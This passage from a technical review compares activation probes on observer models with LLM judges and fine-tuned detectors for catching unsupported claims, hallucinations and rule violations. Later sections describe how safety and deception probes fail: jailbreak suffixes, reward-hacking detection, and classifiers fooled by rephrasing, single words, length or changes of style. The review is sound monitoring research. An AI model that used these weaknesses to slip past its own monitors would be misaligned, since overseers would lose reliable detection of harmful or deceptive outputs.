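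Writing the annotators' rules into the instruction recovers only part of the benefit. Šuppa and Kopčan took the sentences stating such rules from the tuned questions and added them to the original questions, which raised scores by 2.5 points. The full set of tuned questions raised scores by 14.4 points. An insurer that writes down its reviewers' rules should therefore expect some improvement, but probably less than it would get from using the labels directly.

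Haldar and colleagues ran a more direct control in their study of news summaries. They had trained their probes on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, so they used the same ratings to recalibrate the judge's output. One version mapped the judge's average rating to the experts' scale, and another used the probabilities the judge gave to all five possible ratings. For fluency, this closed most of the gap between the judge's published score and the probe, so much of the probe's apparent advantage on that criterion had come from learning how experts use the scale.

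### How many labels a probe needs

The best-known learning curves come from Buckmann and Hill, who compared probes with GPT-4 on 17 sentence-classification tasks, such as the sentiment of financial news. They ran the experiments in late 2023, so the GPT-4 they used is far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. Their probe used the last layer of a compressed Llama 2 7B, which received each sentence with a question about it.

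| Method | Labelled examples in total | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0 | 0.77 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B | 10 | 0.69 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B | 30 | 0.75 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B | 100 | 0.80 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B | 400 | 0.83 |
| Same classifier on OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings | 100 | 0.75 |
| Same classifier on BGE embeddings | 100 | 0.73 |

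According to the paper's summary, 60 to 75 examples per class are enough for a probe to beat GPT-4 on most tasks. This was true of nine of the 17 tasks. Four others needed between 100 and 250 examples per class, and on the remaining four the probe never caught up. One of those four was judging whether central-bank statements favour higher or lower interest rates, for which the annotators had followed a detailed guide.

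Labels explain only part of the probe's lead in these results. With the same 100 examples, the classifier scored five to seven points higher on Llama's hidden states than on the embeddings, and only the Llama version beat GPT-4 on average. A classifier trained on Llama's output scores for the permitted answers did worse than the probe, so the hidden states contained useful information that those scores did not.

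GPT-4 received no examples. On six of the tasks, the team put two to five examples per class into Llama's prompt and trained a probe on the same number. The prompted model was consistently better on two of those tasks. With so few labels, prompting can evidently work better than training a probe, but the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done with 75 examples.

Tillman and Mossing found the same general pattern with GPT-4o. Asking the model was a reasonable baseline, but probes beat it substantially once they had enough training data. Li and colleagues typically had fewer than 100 training examples per grade. But sentences about sentiment are much simpler than an agent's transcript, and the insurer can't tell from any of these numbers how many labelled answers it would need.

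### Fine-tuned models with the same labels

Rathmayr and colleagues compared the Grounding Probe with LettuceDetect, a text encoder that two members of the team had earlier fine-tuned on the same RAGTruth training data. A text encoder processes a whole passage in both directions and outputs labels instead of writing text. The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters, while the observers have 3 to 14 billion. LettuceDetect was trained on the exact stretches of text that annotators had marked, which gave it more detail than the probe's single label per answer.

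The encoder reached an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.894 for the probe on the 14B observer and 0.728 for the same observer when prompted. The encoder, a small model given the labels, therefore made up 0.136 of the probe's 0.166 lead over prompting. The probe's remaining advantage came mostly from summaries, where it scored 0.838 and the encoder 0.746. At the default threshold, the encoder had a higher F1 than the probe (0.792 against 0.763). Averaging the probe's and encoder's scores raised AUROC to 0.924, which suggests that each detects some errors the other misses.

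Fine-tuning did better in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), by Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues. Their verifier checks an agent's output against a list of written rules. As a baseline, they trained linear probes on a frozen Qwen3-4B, and they also fine-tuned all of that model's weights on the task's labels. The table compares both with two prompted models on the four benchmarks where they tested a probe. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each class.

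| Task | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Probe on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-Next-80B, prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, F1 | 49.8 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Following instructions, balanced accuracy | 56.1 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 70.1 |
| Correct steps in mathematics, balanced accuracy | 74.2 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 84.5 |
| Terms of contracts, macro F1 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 84.1 | 71.2 |

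The fine-tuned model beat the probe on every task, narrowly on harmful replies and by 36.5 points on contracts. The probe's design probably explains part of the gap on contracts. It combined states from every layer, but only for the final token. Averaging over tokens might have helped, as it did for Rathmayr and colleagues. The team did not score a probe on their benchmark for checking claims against documents, the one closest to the insurer's task.

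Training on labelled examples does not guarantee that a model will outperform a good zero-shot judge. On a benchmark of conversations with about 14 rules each, Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned their main verifier on 75,031 labelled conversation-rule pairs. The verifier detected rule-breaking conversations with an F1 of 0.885. Gemma 4 26B, a larger open model that reasoned before answering, scored 0.922 without training on the task.

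With very few labels, fine-tuning can do worse than a probe. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) trained on only 16 examples per class. A classifier on a frozen encoder averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for full fine-tuning and 86.2% for LoRA, whose results varied widely between runs. A form of fine-tuning that phrases the task as a prompt scored 90.5%, so the low scores came from the fine-tuning method as well as the number of labels. Maiya and colleagues found that probes beat fine-tuning when both had the same number of labels, but they expect fine-tuning to overtake probes as labels become plentiful.

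Labels made little difference on one dataset, MT-Bench, which contains chatbot answers that people had compared. Probes trained with and without labels both reached an F1 of about 0.8 there and beat prompting.

A fine-tuned judge is less flexible than a prompted one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that fine-tuning a language model on a single judging task turns it into a classifier overfitted to that task. Replacing the model's written verdict with a newly trained output layer made little difference, and a small DeBERTa encoder did about as well. If the insurer later wanted to check for something else, a fine-tuned judge would have the same limitation as a probe.

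### Labels from a different dataset

A trained detector's advantage may depend on having labelled examples from the same source as the test data. Emotion classification is a useful analogy, although it does not involve judging a model's behaviour. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two encoders on each of ten social-media datasets and compared them with models that received only instructions. The datasets covered five languages, and their labels were all reduced to joy, sadness, anger and fear.

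The three leading zero-shot systems, Jev, GPT-6 Luna and a version of GPT-6 Luna that returns probabilities, averaged a macro F1 of 0.706 to 0.708. The better encoder, tabularisai, averaged 0.717 when it had trained on the dataset it was tested on. That is a gap of about one point, but the true gap could be as large as four to five points. The gap also varied widely between datasets. On GoEmotions, which has by far the most training texts, the zero-shot systems trailed the encoders by 17 to 22 points, while on a German dataset they led by 13 to 16.

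When two encoders were trained on one of the ten datasets and tested on another, Tabularisai's accuracy fell by 16.3 points and XLM-EMO's by 9.5. This left them about 15 and 8 points behind the zero-shot systems, though the zero-shot lead over XLM-EMO may not hold on new datasets. XLM-EMO also scored lower after this fine-tuning than its public version did, at 0.596 compared with 0.616. Training a probe cannot degrade the observer, because the observer's weights stay frozen, but the probe can still learn patterns specific to one dataset.

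Pitis and colleagues saw a similar effect with rules drawn from regulations. Their questions left out the conditions that determine when each rule applies. A fine-tuned model could learn these from its training labels, whereas GPT-5.4 had to guess them. On familiar regulations, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 88.2% and GPT-5.4, with a low reasoning setting, scored 83.9%. This lead disappeared on conversations from healthcare and payment processing, which brought in two new regulations, even though about half of these cases still used familiar rules. Qwen3-4B scored 75.3% on them and GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%. A version of the fine-tuned model first trained on 394,000 verdicts about other criteria kept a lead of about two points.

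### Who wrote the labels

Human annotators labelled RAGTruth, but many training sets take their labels from another model. A probe trained on a frontier judge's verdicts learns to predict that judge, including its consistent mistakes. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of answers and the probe agrees with it on 95%. The probe's accuracy could then be anywhere from 85%, if it disagrees only where the judge is right, to 95%, if it disagrees only where the judge is wrong. When the judge's verdicts also serve as the test labels, the judge scores 100% and no probe can beat it.

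DeepSeek-V3 assigned both the training and test grades for Li and colleagues' probes, so the probes' scores measure agreement with DeepSeek-V3 rather than accuracy.

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, collected 563,216 pairs of prompts and responses, many from attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. They labelled each response by a majority vote of seven automated judges and trained on these labels. The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

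The team then tested two encoders on 42,899 new examples, using labels from the original benchmarks. The smaller encoder, with 150 million parameters, had an F1 of 0.547. It beat four of the seven judges whose votes had determined its training labels, including one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.319), but not the best judge (0.767). Voting can evidently cancel some of the judges' individual errors.

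The test labels are questionable. According to the paper, they describe the safety of the prompt, not the response, so a model's refusal of a harmful request could count as harmful. Yet the reported precision, recall and alarm rates imply that only about 5% of examples are labelled harmful, which is surprisingly low for prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests.

Jeon and colleagues also scored everything on a subset where the judges largely agreed. The Claude judge's F1 rose from 0.319 on the full test to 0.999 on this subset. The encoders improved too, with the best reaching 0.900. The subset was easier, but it also favoured the judges because it kept only positives that they had confirmed, which guaranteed them perfect precision. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels are limiting the encoders' performance, but a subset selected by the judges' agreement cannot establish this.

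Better labelling methods can reduce the errors that a detector inherits. For their 394,000 verdicts, Pitis and colleagues first used labels from the model that had generated the examples. These labels matched the majority of human annotators on 73.9% of the 69 cases the researchers could score. Relabelling with two other models, and a third to settle disagreements, raised this to 88.4%. The verifier still inherits the remaining errors.

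Rathmayr and colleagues warn that RAGTruth's human labels follow the same annotation rules in the training and test data, so a good test score alone doesn't show that the probe detects unsupported claims in general. A probe that learns its annotators' rules may be an advantage for the insurer, provided that its own reviewers write the labels and apply the rules it wants to enforce.

### If labels are cheap

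An insurer choosing a checker can reasonably care less than a researcher about where the probe's lead comes from, because it wants the finished tool that catches the most errors. If a few hundred labels make a probe better than a zero-shot frontier judge, the comparison is fair for the insurer's purposes.

Buckmann and Hill add that the insurer would need labels even if it chose the zero-shot judge, because it has to measure the judge's accuracy. If a judge gets 75% of 50 labelled cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 25 percentage points wide. With 250 cases it is still 11 points wide. The insurer could use the same cases to train and test a probe through cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the cases and tests on the rest. In tests with up to 400 labels, GPT-4 was reliably better than the probe at some number of labels on three of the 17 tasks,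 and the probe was reliably better at the largest number on seven.

This argument supports using the labels, but not necessarily to train a probe. Once the insurer has 500 labels, it can also use them to tune a judge's prompt or fine-tune a small model, and the results from Šuppa and Kopčan suggest that either could rival a probe.

Labels also take more work to collect when faults are rare. If 2% of answers contain a fabrication, reviewers would have to check 3,000 to 3,750 randomly chosen answers to find 60 to 75 examples. A frontier judge could pick out suspicious answers for them to check first, but the probe would then learn mainly from the kinds of fabrication the judge already detects.

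## Does a probe work on models whose outputs it was not trained on?

The insurer's labelled answers all come from one closed model, which its vendor will eventually replace. An own-state probe would stop working on the day of the switch, because the new model's hidden states have a different layout. An observer probe would keep running, because the observer turns text from any model into hidden states, from which the probe computes σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

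The probe's accuracy can still change, because *w* and *b* were fitted to separate supported from unsupported answers in one collection, and the new model may make different errors. Suppose the old model mostly got figures wrong, such as writing 60 days instead of 30, while the new one copies figures correctly but sometimes applies the deadline for travel insurance to home insurance. Every phrase in such an answer appears somewhere in the documents, so a probe that learned from invented figures may miss the error.

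The new model may also write in a different style, which can shift the probe's scores enough to make the old threshold wrong, even if the probe still ranks answers perfectly. In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers, one for conflict with the documents (0 or 1) and one for chattiness. Chattier models made more errors in the training data, so the probe learned weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1. For a model with a chattiness of 0, supported answers score σ(−1) = 0.27 and unsupported ones score σ(1) = 0.73. For a new model with a chattiness of 1.5, the scores are σ(0.5) = 0.62 and σ(2.5) = 0.92. The AUROC is 1 for both models, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all of the new model's answers, including the supported ones.

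A better model makes fewer errors, so a larger share of the probe's alarms are false. Suppose a probe catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If 30% of answers are unsupported, 87% of its alarms are correct. If only 3% are unsupported, 33% of its alarms are correct.

### Observer probes in 2025

At least two teams used observer probing, in which the probed model did not write the text, before the Grounding Probe. O'Neill and colleagues published their observer paper in July 2025, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reported tests on other models' text that September. Rathmayr and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier work of this kind.

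O'Neill and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of four observer models, GPT-2 Small and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They gave each observer a news article or a short story, followed by text whose last sentence either fitted the source or did not. On news summaries, the probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma reached an F1 of 0.98 and the one on GPT-2 Small reached 0.78. On the stories, which contained purely logical contradictions such as a bald character going for a haircut, the probe on the 9-billion-parameter model reached about 0.75 and the one on the 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a classifier that used only word overlap. Each observer had its own single direction that separated the two kinds of sentence.

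OpenAI models wrote both the sound and the faulty sentences, so the observers were judging text they had not written. But the training and test sentences came from the same models, so the study did not test text from an unfamiliar model. The team also told the models to insert the errors, and warns that deliberate errors may contain telltale patterns that spontaneous ones lack.

Two of their other results suggest how a new writing style could mislead such a probe. When they ran the 9-billion-parameter model's probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as least hallucinated were full of repeated phrases. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, they also pushed the hidden states at the start of a summary along the direction of that model's own probe. The strongest push towards "supported" produced a repetition rate of 84% and a hallucination rate of 35%. The strongest push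 the other way brought repetition below 5% and hallucination to 86%, as judged by GPT-4.1. The probe may therefore partly measure how closely a text repeats what came before. If so, it could rate a model that paraphrases its sources as less reliable than one that copies them.

### Leaving one generator out

RAGTruth is well suited to testing a probe on an unfamiliar generator because six models answered the same prompts. The table compares the Grounding Probe on the 14-billion-parameter observer with LettuceDetect, the fine-tuned text encoder. The probe was trained on answers from all six models.

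| Generator | Unsupported answers | Grounding Probe, AUROC | LettuceDetect, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 |
| Average of the six | – | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| All answers mixed | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.864 |

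A detector can raise its mixed score by telling the generators apart. For example, a detector that gave every Mistral-7B answer the same high score and every GPT-4 answer the same low score would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on a mixture of the two models' answers, but only 0.5 on either model alone. The insurer would check one new model at a time, so the average of 0.857 is a better guide for it than the mixed score of 0.894.

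All six generators were in the training data, so these scores do not show how well the probe works on a new one. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with one generator left out, in three designs. In the first, they compared probes trained with and without that generator's answers, keeping the total number of answers the same so that a smaller training set could not explain a drop.

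This design has two weaknesses. RAGTruth pairs each of its 2,514 training contexts with answers from all six generators, so the probe had already processed the test documents alongside the other five models' answers. Because the training size stays constant, adding one generator's answers also displaces some of the others'. The remaining two designs address these problems.

| Design | What it controls for | Effect on AUROC of leaving the generator out |
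|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of training answers | Amount of training data | +0.002 to +0.004, depending on the observer; −0.012 to +0.027 for individual generators |
| Split by source document | Test documents that also appear in training | −0.003 on average; interval from −0.018 to +0.013 |
| Generator stays in, with fewer answers from the others | Answers pushed out by the equal-size rule | +0.001 after correction; interval from −0.011 to +0.013 |

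A positive number means that the probe did better when trained without that generator's outputs. The average effects are close to zero, but they vary between generators by up to about 0.02, so the team describes 0.02 as a bound on the loss and does not claim that the loss is zero.

The designs do not test several changes that the insurer would face. When Llama 2 13B is held out, two other sizes of Llama 2 stay in the training data, and when GPT-4 is held out, GPT-3.5-turbo stays. Only Mistral-7B has no close relative among the other five models. Holding out a whole family would be a harder test. All six models date from 2023, and the same annotation rules apply to all their answers.

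The bound also concerns AUROC within each generator's answers, which would not change if all the scores shifted by the same amount. In the toy example with the chatty model, all three designs would have shown no loss, even though the probe flagged every answer. The insurer would need some labelled answers from the new model to reset its threshold.

Testing a probe on a new model would take quite a lot of that model's answers if the model is good, because few of them would contain unsupported claims. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers did, so the AUROC for the combined score of the Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.807 to 0.930.

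### Invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues studied a different kind of hallucination in more recent models. They had five open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B) write long answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, citation or similar detail and labelled it as supported or not. The detectors scored every token, and each detail received the highest score among its tokens.

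The team trained a detector on each model with that model's own answers, then tested it on the answers of the other four. AUROC on the other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on the model's own. Each detector had no supporting documents or web search, so it had to rely on information stored in its model and on cues in the text.

These detectors combined a linear classifier with LoRA adapters in earlier layers, which change the hidden states the classifier receives, so they were not linear probes on frozen models. Obeso and colleagues did train purely linear probes, but they report results for those only on text from the probed model itself. On the main set of long answers, the linear probes scored 0.854 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.867 for Llama 3.3 70B, while the LoRA versions scored 0.894 and 0.905. A linear probe might transfer just as well, because it has far fewer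 weights that could fit patterns specific to one generator, but the experiment did not test this.

The gap of 0.02 to 0.04 also has two possible causes. When a detector judges another model's answers, the text differs from what it was trained on, and the states it reads come from a model that did not write the text. The comparison cannot separate these two effects.

In a second experiment, the team varied only the source of the training text. They trained a detector on Mistral Small 24B using either that model's own labelled answers or those of Llama 3.1 8B, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. If the same holds for answers based on documents, the insurer could keep using its existing labels after the vendor changes models and avoid the expense of new ones.

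Label errors limit what we can conclude from these small differences. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Because Claude labelled the answers of all five models, a detector could also learn Claude's mistakes from one model's answers, repeat them on another's, and be scored as correct.

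### A small observer and a larger writer

An observer can be smaller than the generator. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) gave Mistral-7B's answers to the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 and trained classifiers on SmolLM2's hidden states to find the exact token where each unsupported passage begins. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on Mistral's own hidden states.

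Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began an unsupported passage. When positives are this rare, AUROC can be high even if most alarms are false, so the team used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms. Random guessing would score 0.005 on this metric.

| Classifier | Mistral-7B's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
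| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with sequence rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with sequence rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

A conditional random field learns the sequence rules, which determine which labels can follow each other. For example, a passage must begin before it can continue. SmolLM2's states gave better results with these rules than without them. None of the classifiers is linear, so some of the detection may happen in the classifier rather than the observer.

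The differences are also tiny. With the best classifier, SmolLM2 found about 11 of the 57 starting points and Mistral about 12, with similar precision. Gupta and Buscaldi ran each classifier once, with a single random seed, and call the evidence preliminary. The result suggests that a smaller outside model can be enough. It does not show that a detector works on a generator missing from its training data, because they trained the SmolLM2 classifier on labelled Mistral answers.

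### When the new generator is stronger

Vendors usually replace a model with a better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates such upgrades to test language models trained to write verdicts. Like probes, these judges are trained on outputs from one set of models and then have to judge outputs from another.

The team divided open models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. Each test case paired a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same model. The judge saw the pair in both orders and had to pick the correct solution each time. A judge that guessed independently each time would succeed in 25% of cases. The weak and strong tests used the same problems, none of which appeared in training.

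The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right after training that combined two common methods, imitation of good verdicts and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer good verdicts to bad ones.

| Judge | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
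| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

Every judge trained on weak models' outputs did worse on strong models' outputs. Across the three judges and three training methods, the drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points and averaged 3.6. But the same judges without training dropped by 3.5 points on average. Much of the drop may therefore be because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, which would also affect a zero-shot judge.

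Training on the strong models' solutions still helped. It raised scores on the strong test by 0.3 to 7.6 points, while scores on the weak test changed by anywhere from a 3.3-point loss to a 2.1-point gain. An insurer that retrains on the new model's answers would therefore probably lose little when checking the old model's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the drops were smaller, at 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining raised scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

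Updating an old judge was less effective than training a new one from scratch. The team took judges trained with DPO alone on weak models' solutions and trained them for one more round on strong models' solutions. In the version the team highlights, this raised Llama's score on the strong mathematics test from 33.9 to 37.2 and Mistral-24B's from 65.4 to 66.1, and left Ministral's at about 54.9. Judges trained from scratch on strong models' solutions scored 40.9, 69.7 and 59.2 respectively.

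Retraining a linear probe is quick. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes per observer to process all the training answers and fit the probe. The insurer would need far longer to get new labels.

Probes also seem to do worse on text from stronger generators. The Grounding Probe had its two lowest AUROCs on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, even though both were in its training data. LettuceDetect also scored low on both, so the cause is not specific to hidden states. However, the probe did better on Llama 2 70B than on the 7B version, so the pattern does not always hold.

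Obeso and colleagues found that all their detectors did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that this text may contain correct facts that a smaller detector's model has not learned, so the detector cannot distinguish them from fabrications. Detectors built on larger models did better on text from every generator, but they also had more trainable LoRA weights. Gaps in knowledge should matter less for the insurer, because its observer receives the policy documents along with the answer.

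None of these studies compares a probe with a frontier judge on a generator whose outputs the probe was not trained on. A stronger generator may make the task harder for both, so a drop in the probe's score would not by itself justify the insurer switching to the judge.

### Moving the detector to another model's internals

So far, the observer has stayed the same while the generator changed. It is much harder to train a detector on one model's internal states and then use it on another's. Each weight in a linear probe applies to one component of the hidden state, and different models store the same information in different components. If one model represents an error as (3, 0) and another as (0, 3), a probe with weights (1, 0) scores the error as 3 in the first model and 0 in the second. The models' hidden states may also have different lengths.

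In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by using attention maps instead of hidden states. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which add information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. A head's attention map records how much each token drew on each earlier one. Attention maps have the same meaning in every model, but the heads are not in a matching order. For example, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but for one hallucinated token, a measure of each head's attention to the source documents had a correlation of only 0.04 between heads in the same position in the two models.

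LEMON is a neural network designed so that reordering the attention heads within a layer does not change its output. It treats the text as a graph, with tokens as points and attention as the links between them. Each link carries one number for every layer and head. The network passes information along the links, averages the result over all layers and heads, and scores each stretch of eight tokens. It also uses the probability that the generator gave each token it wrote.

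In the main test, the team trained LEMON on the internals of five models and applied it to a sixth without using any labels from that model. They repeated this for six models on RAGTruth's three tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for the better of two versions of LEMON and for two simpler methods.

| Model left out | Hidden-state probe | Token probability | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.529 | 0.578 | 0.749 |
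| Llama 2 13B | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.510 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.503 | 0.583 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.493 | 0.616 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.522 | 0.611 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.514 | 0.598 | 0.694 |

The hidden-state probe did little better than guessing, as the mismatch between components would predict. It was also a weak baseline, because the team read layer 24 in every model and padded shorter hidden states with zeros, without first aligning the models. A fairer test of whether hidden-state probes transfer between models would describe each state by its distances to a set of reference examples, as in the relative-representations method mentioned earlier.

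LEMON also stayed well ahead of the simpler methods when trained on a single model and tested on the other five. Its average AUROC was 0.677 on two question-answering datasets and ten models that were new to it, compared with 0.538 for token probability. Label noise may lower some of the scores in the main test. People labelled the answers of the Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, but Qwen2.5-32B labelled those of the other three models, and an audit found that Qwen2.5-32B often flagged supported statements.

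LEMON's AUROCs cannot be compared directly with the Grounding Probe's, because LEMON scores short stretches of text and the Grounding Probe scores whole answers. LEMON needs the generator's attention maps, so the insurer could not use it on a closed model.

Using an observer avoids the alignment problem as long as the observer stays the same. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test moving a probe from one observer to another, and they expect it would fail. Replacing the observer means fitting a new probe, but it requires no new labels, since the labels describe the text. The insurer would run its labelled answers through the new observer and fit the probe on the results. The team estimates that this would take under an hour of computing per observer, plus a search for a good layer if the architecture is unfamiliar.

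### Behaviours other than hallucination

Almost all the evidence on models whose outputs a probe was not trained on concerns hallucination. The exception among these studies is a jailbreak test by Bar-Shalom and colleagues. They took 3,000 harmful requests, added a string of characters designed to defeat safety training, and recorded which models gave harmful help. Attack success rates ranged from 8% for Llama 2 13B to 52% for Mistral-Nemo.

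Each monitor had to predict whether an attack would work on a model left out of its training. LEMON's two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.633. A simple measure of the model's attention to its instructions reached 0.585, and a hidden-state probe reached 0.472. These monitors used the attacked model's internals and predicted the outcome before it had written anything, so the test doesn't show how well an observer would judge finished text.

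The reward-hacking studies do not isolate the effect of testing a probe on an unfamiliar agent. Belenky and colleagues used the same agents for training and testing. Quan and colleagues' held-out datasets differ from the training data in their tasks and types of cheating as well as in the models that produced them.

*Terminal Wrench* would allow a cleaner test, since three agents attempted its tasks. Researchers could train an observer probe on transcripts from two of the agents and test it on transcripts from the third, using tasks that were not in the training data. They would also have to run a zero-shot judge on the same test transcripts, because some agents' hacks are harder to detect than others'.

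## Does the probe detect the behaviour, or the wording and topic of its training data?

The tests on unfamiliar generators kept the tasks and annotation rules the same. A probe's performance may drop far more when the subject, format or style changes, because training favours any pattern that separates the labelled examples, whether or not it relates to the behaviour.

Suppose the insurer's model tends to write "usually" when the policy doesn't answer the question and the model has to guess. Most unsupported answers in the training data then contain a hedge and most supported ones don't, so a probe can score well by detecting hedges.

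In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers, one for conflict with the documents and one for hedging. Unsupported training answers have the state (1, 1) and supported ones (0, 0). A probe with weights (2, 2) and a constant of −2 scores unsupported answers σ(2) = 0.88 and supported ones σ(−2) = 0.12. A probe with weights (1, 3) and the same constant gives the same scores, so no test on similar answers can distinguish the probes. A new model's unsupported answers are confident and its supported ones are hedged, so their states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first probe scores every answer 0.5, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The second scores unsupported answers 0.27 and supported ones 0.73, so its AUROC falls to 0.

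An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the probe still separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. At 0.2, a sound answer outscores an unsupported one in 80% of pairs. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.8, but the insurer can't know to do this without labelled answers from the new source. Until it has them, most of the alarms will flag sound answers.

### Words, length and style

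*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tested whether linear probes that detect malicious intent in prompts rely on such cues by removing the words that best predicted the label. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. Deleting words can also delete the evidence of malice, which would explain a fall to 0.5 (chance level) but not a near-complete reversal. The reversal suggests that whatever cues remained led the probes to the wrong label.

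*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers trained on models' hidden states to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the classifiers labelled 83–100% of them correctly. They had evidently learned how harmful requests in those datasets are phrased. They also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

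A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences did nearly as well as the hidden-state classifiers on the original data, with accuracy mostly above 95%. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the hidden-state classifiers caught between 0% and 43%. Those collections contain no harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the classifiers failed to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones or only used the wrong threshold.

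The training data made this failure likely, because the ordinary prompts came from general instruction sets and rarely looked like the harmful ones. The hidden states may still have contained the difference in meaning, and *Structured but Silent* gives some evidence that hidden states can. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the targeted label right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers using word sequences or sentence embeddings. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a word-count classifier did significantly worse than its attention probe on new datasets. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for probes and 0.83 for word counts, which miss sarcasm and much of the meaning that depends on how words combine.

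Subject matter can mislead a probe as well. According to a note in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the safety group's deception probe gave much lower scores to responses that had nothing to do with deception. The probe may therefore partly detect whether text is about deception. A second probe, trained on role-play, distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones but not from these unrelated ones.

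Length is easier to check because it is a single number. Rathmayr and colleagues ranked the RAGTruth answers by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.664. They then sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length and compared answers only within each group. On this stricter test the Grounding Probe still reached 0.881, only 0.013 below its usual score, so it does much more than measure length. They did not isolate other cues, such as vocabulary.

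*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that length mattered much more in a test that varied the persona in a conversation. For Llama-3.1-8B, response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995. The probes beat length in only one of the four model families, by 0.025. A probe can therefore score well and still be worse than counting the words in the response.

A nearly perfect probe can fail when the style of the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, but their performance fell sharply under eight changes of style. A summary of the paper lists pirate talk, Shakespearean English and slang among the styles, and gives an average AUROC of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest.

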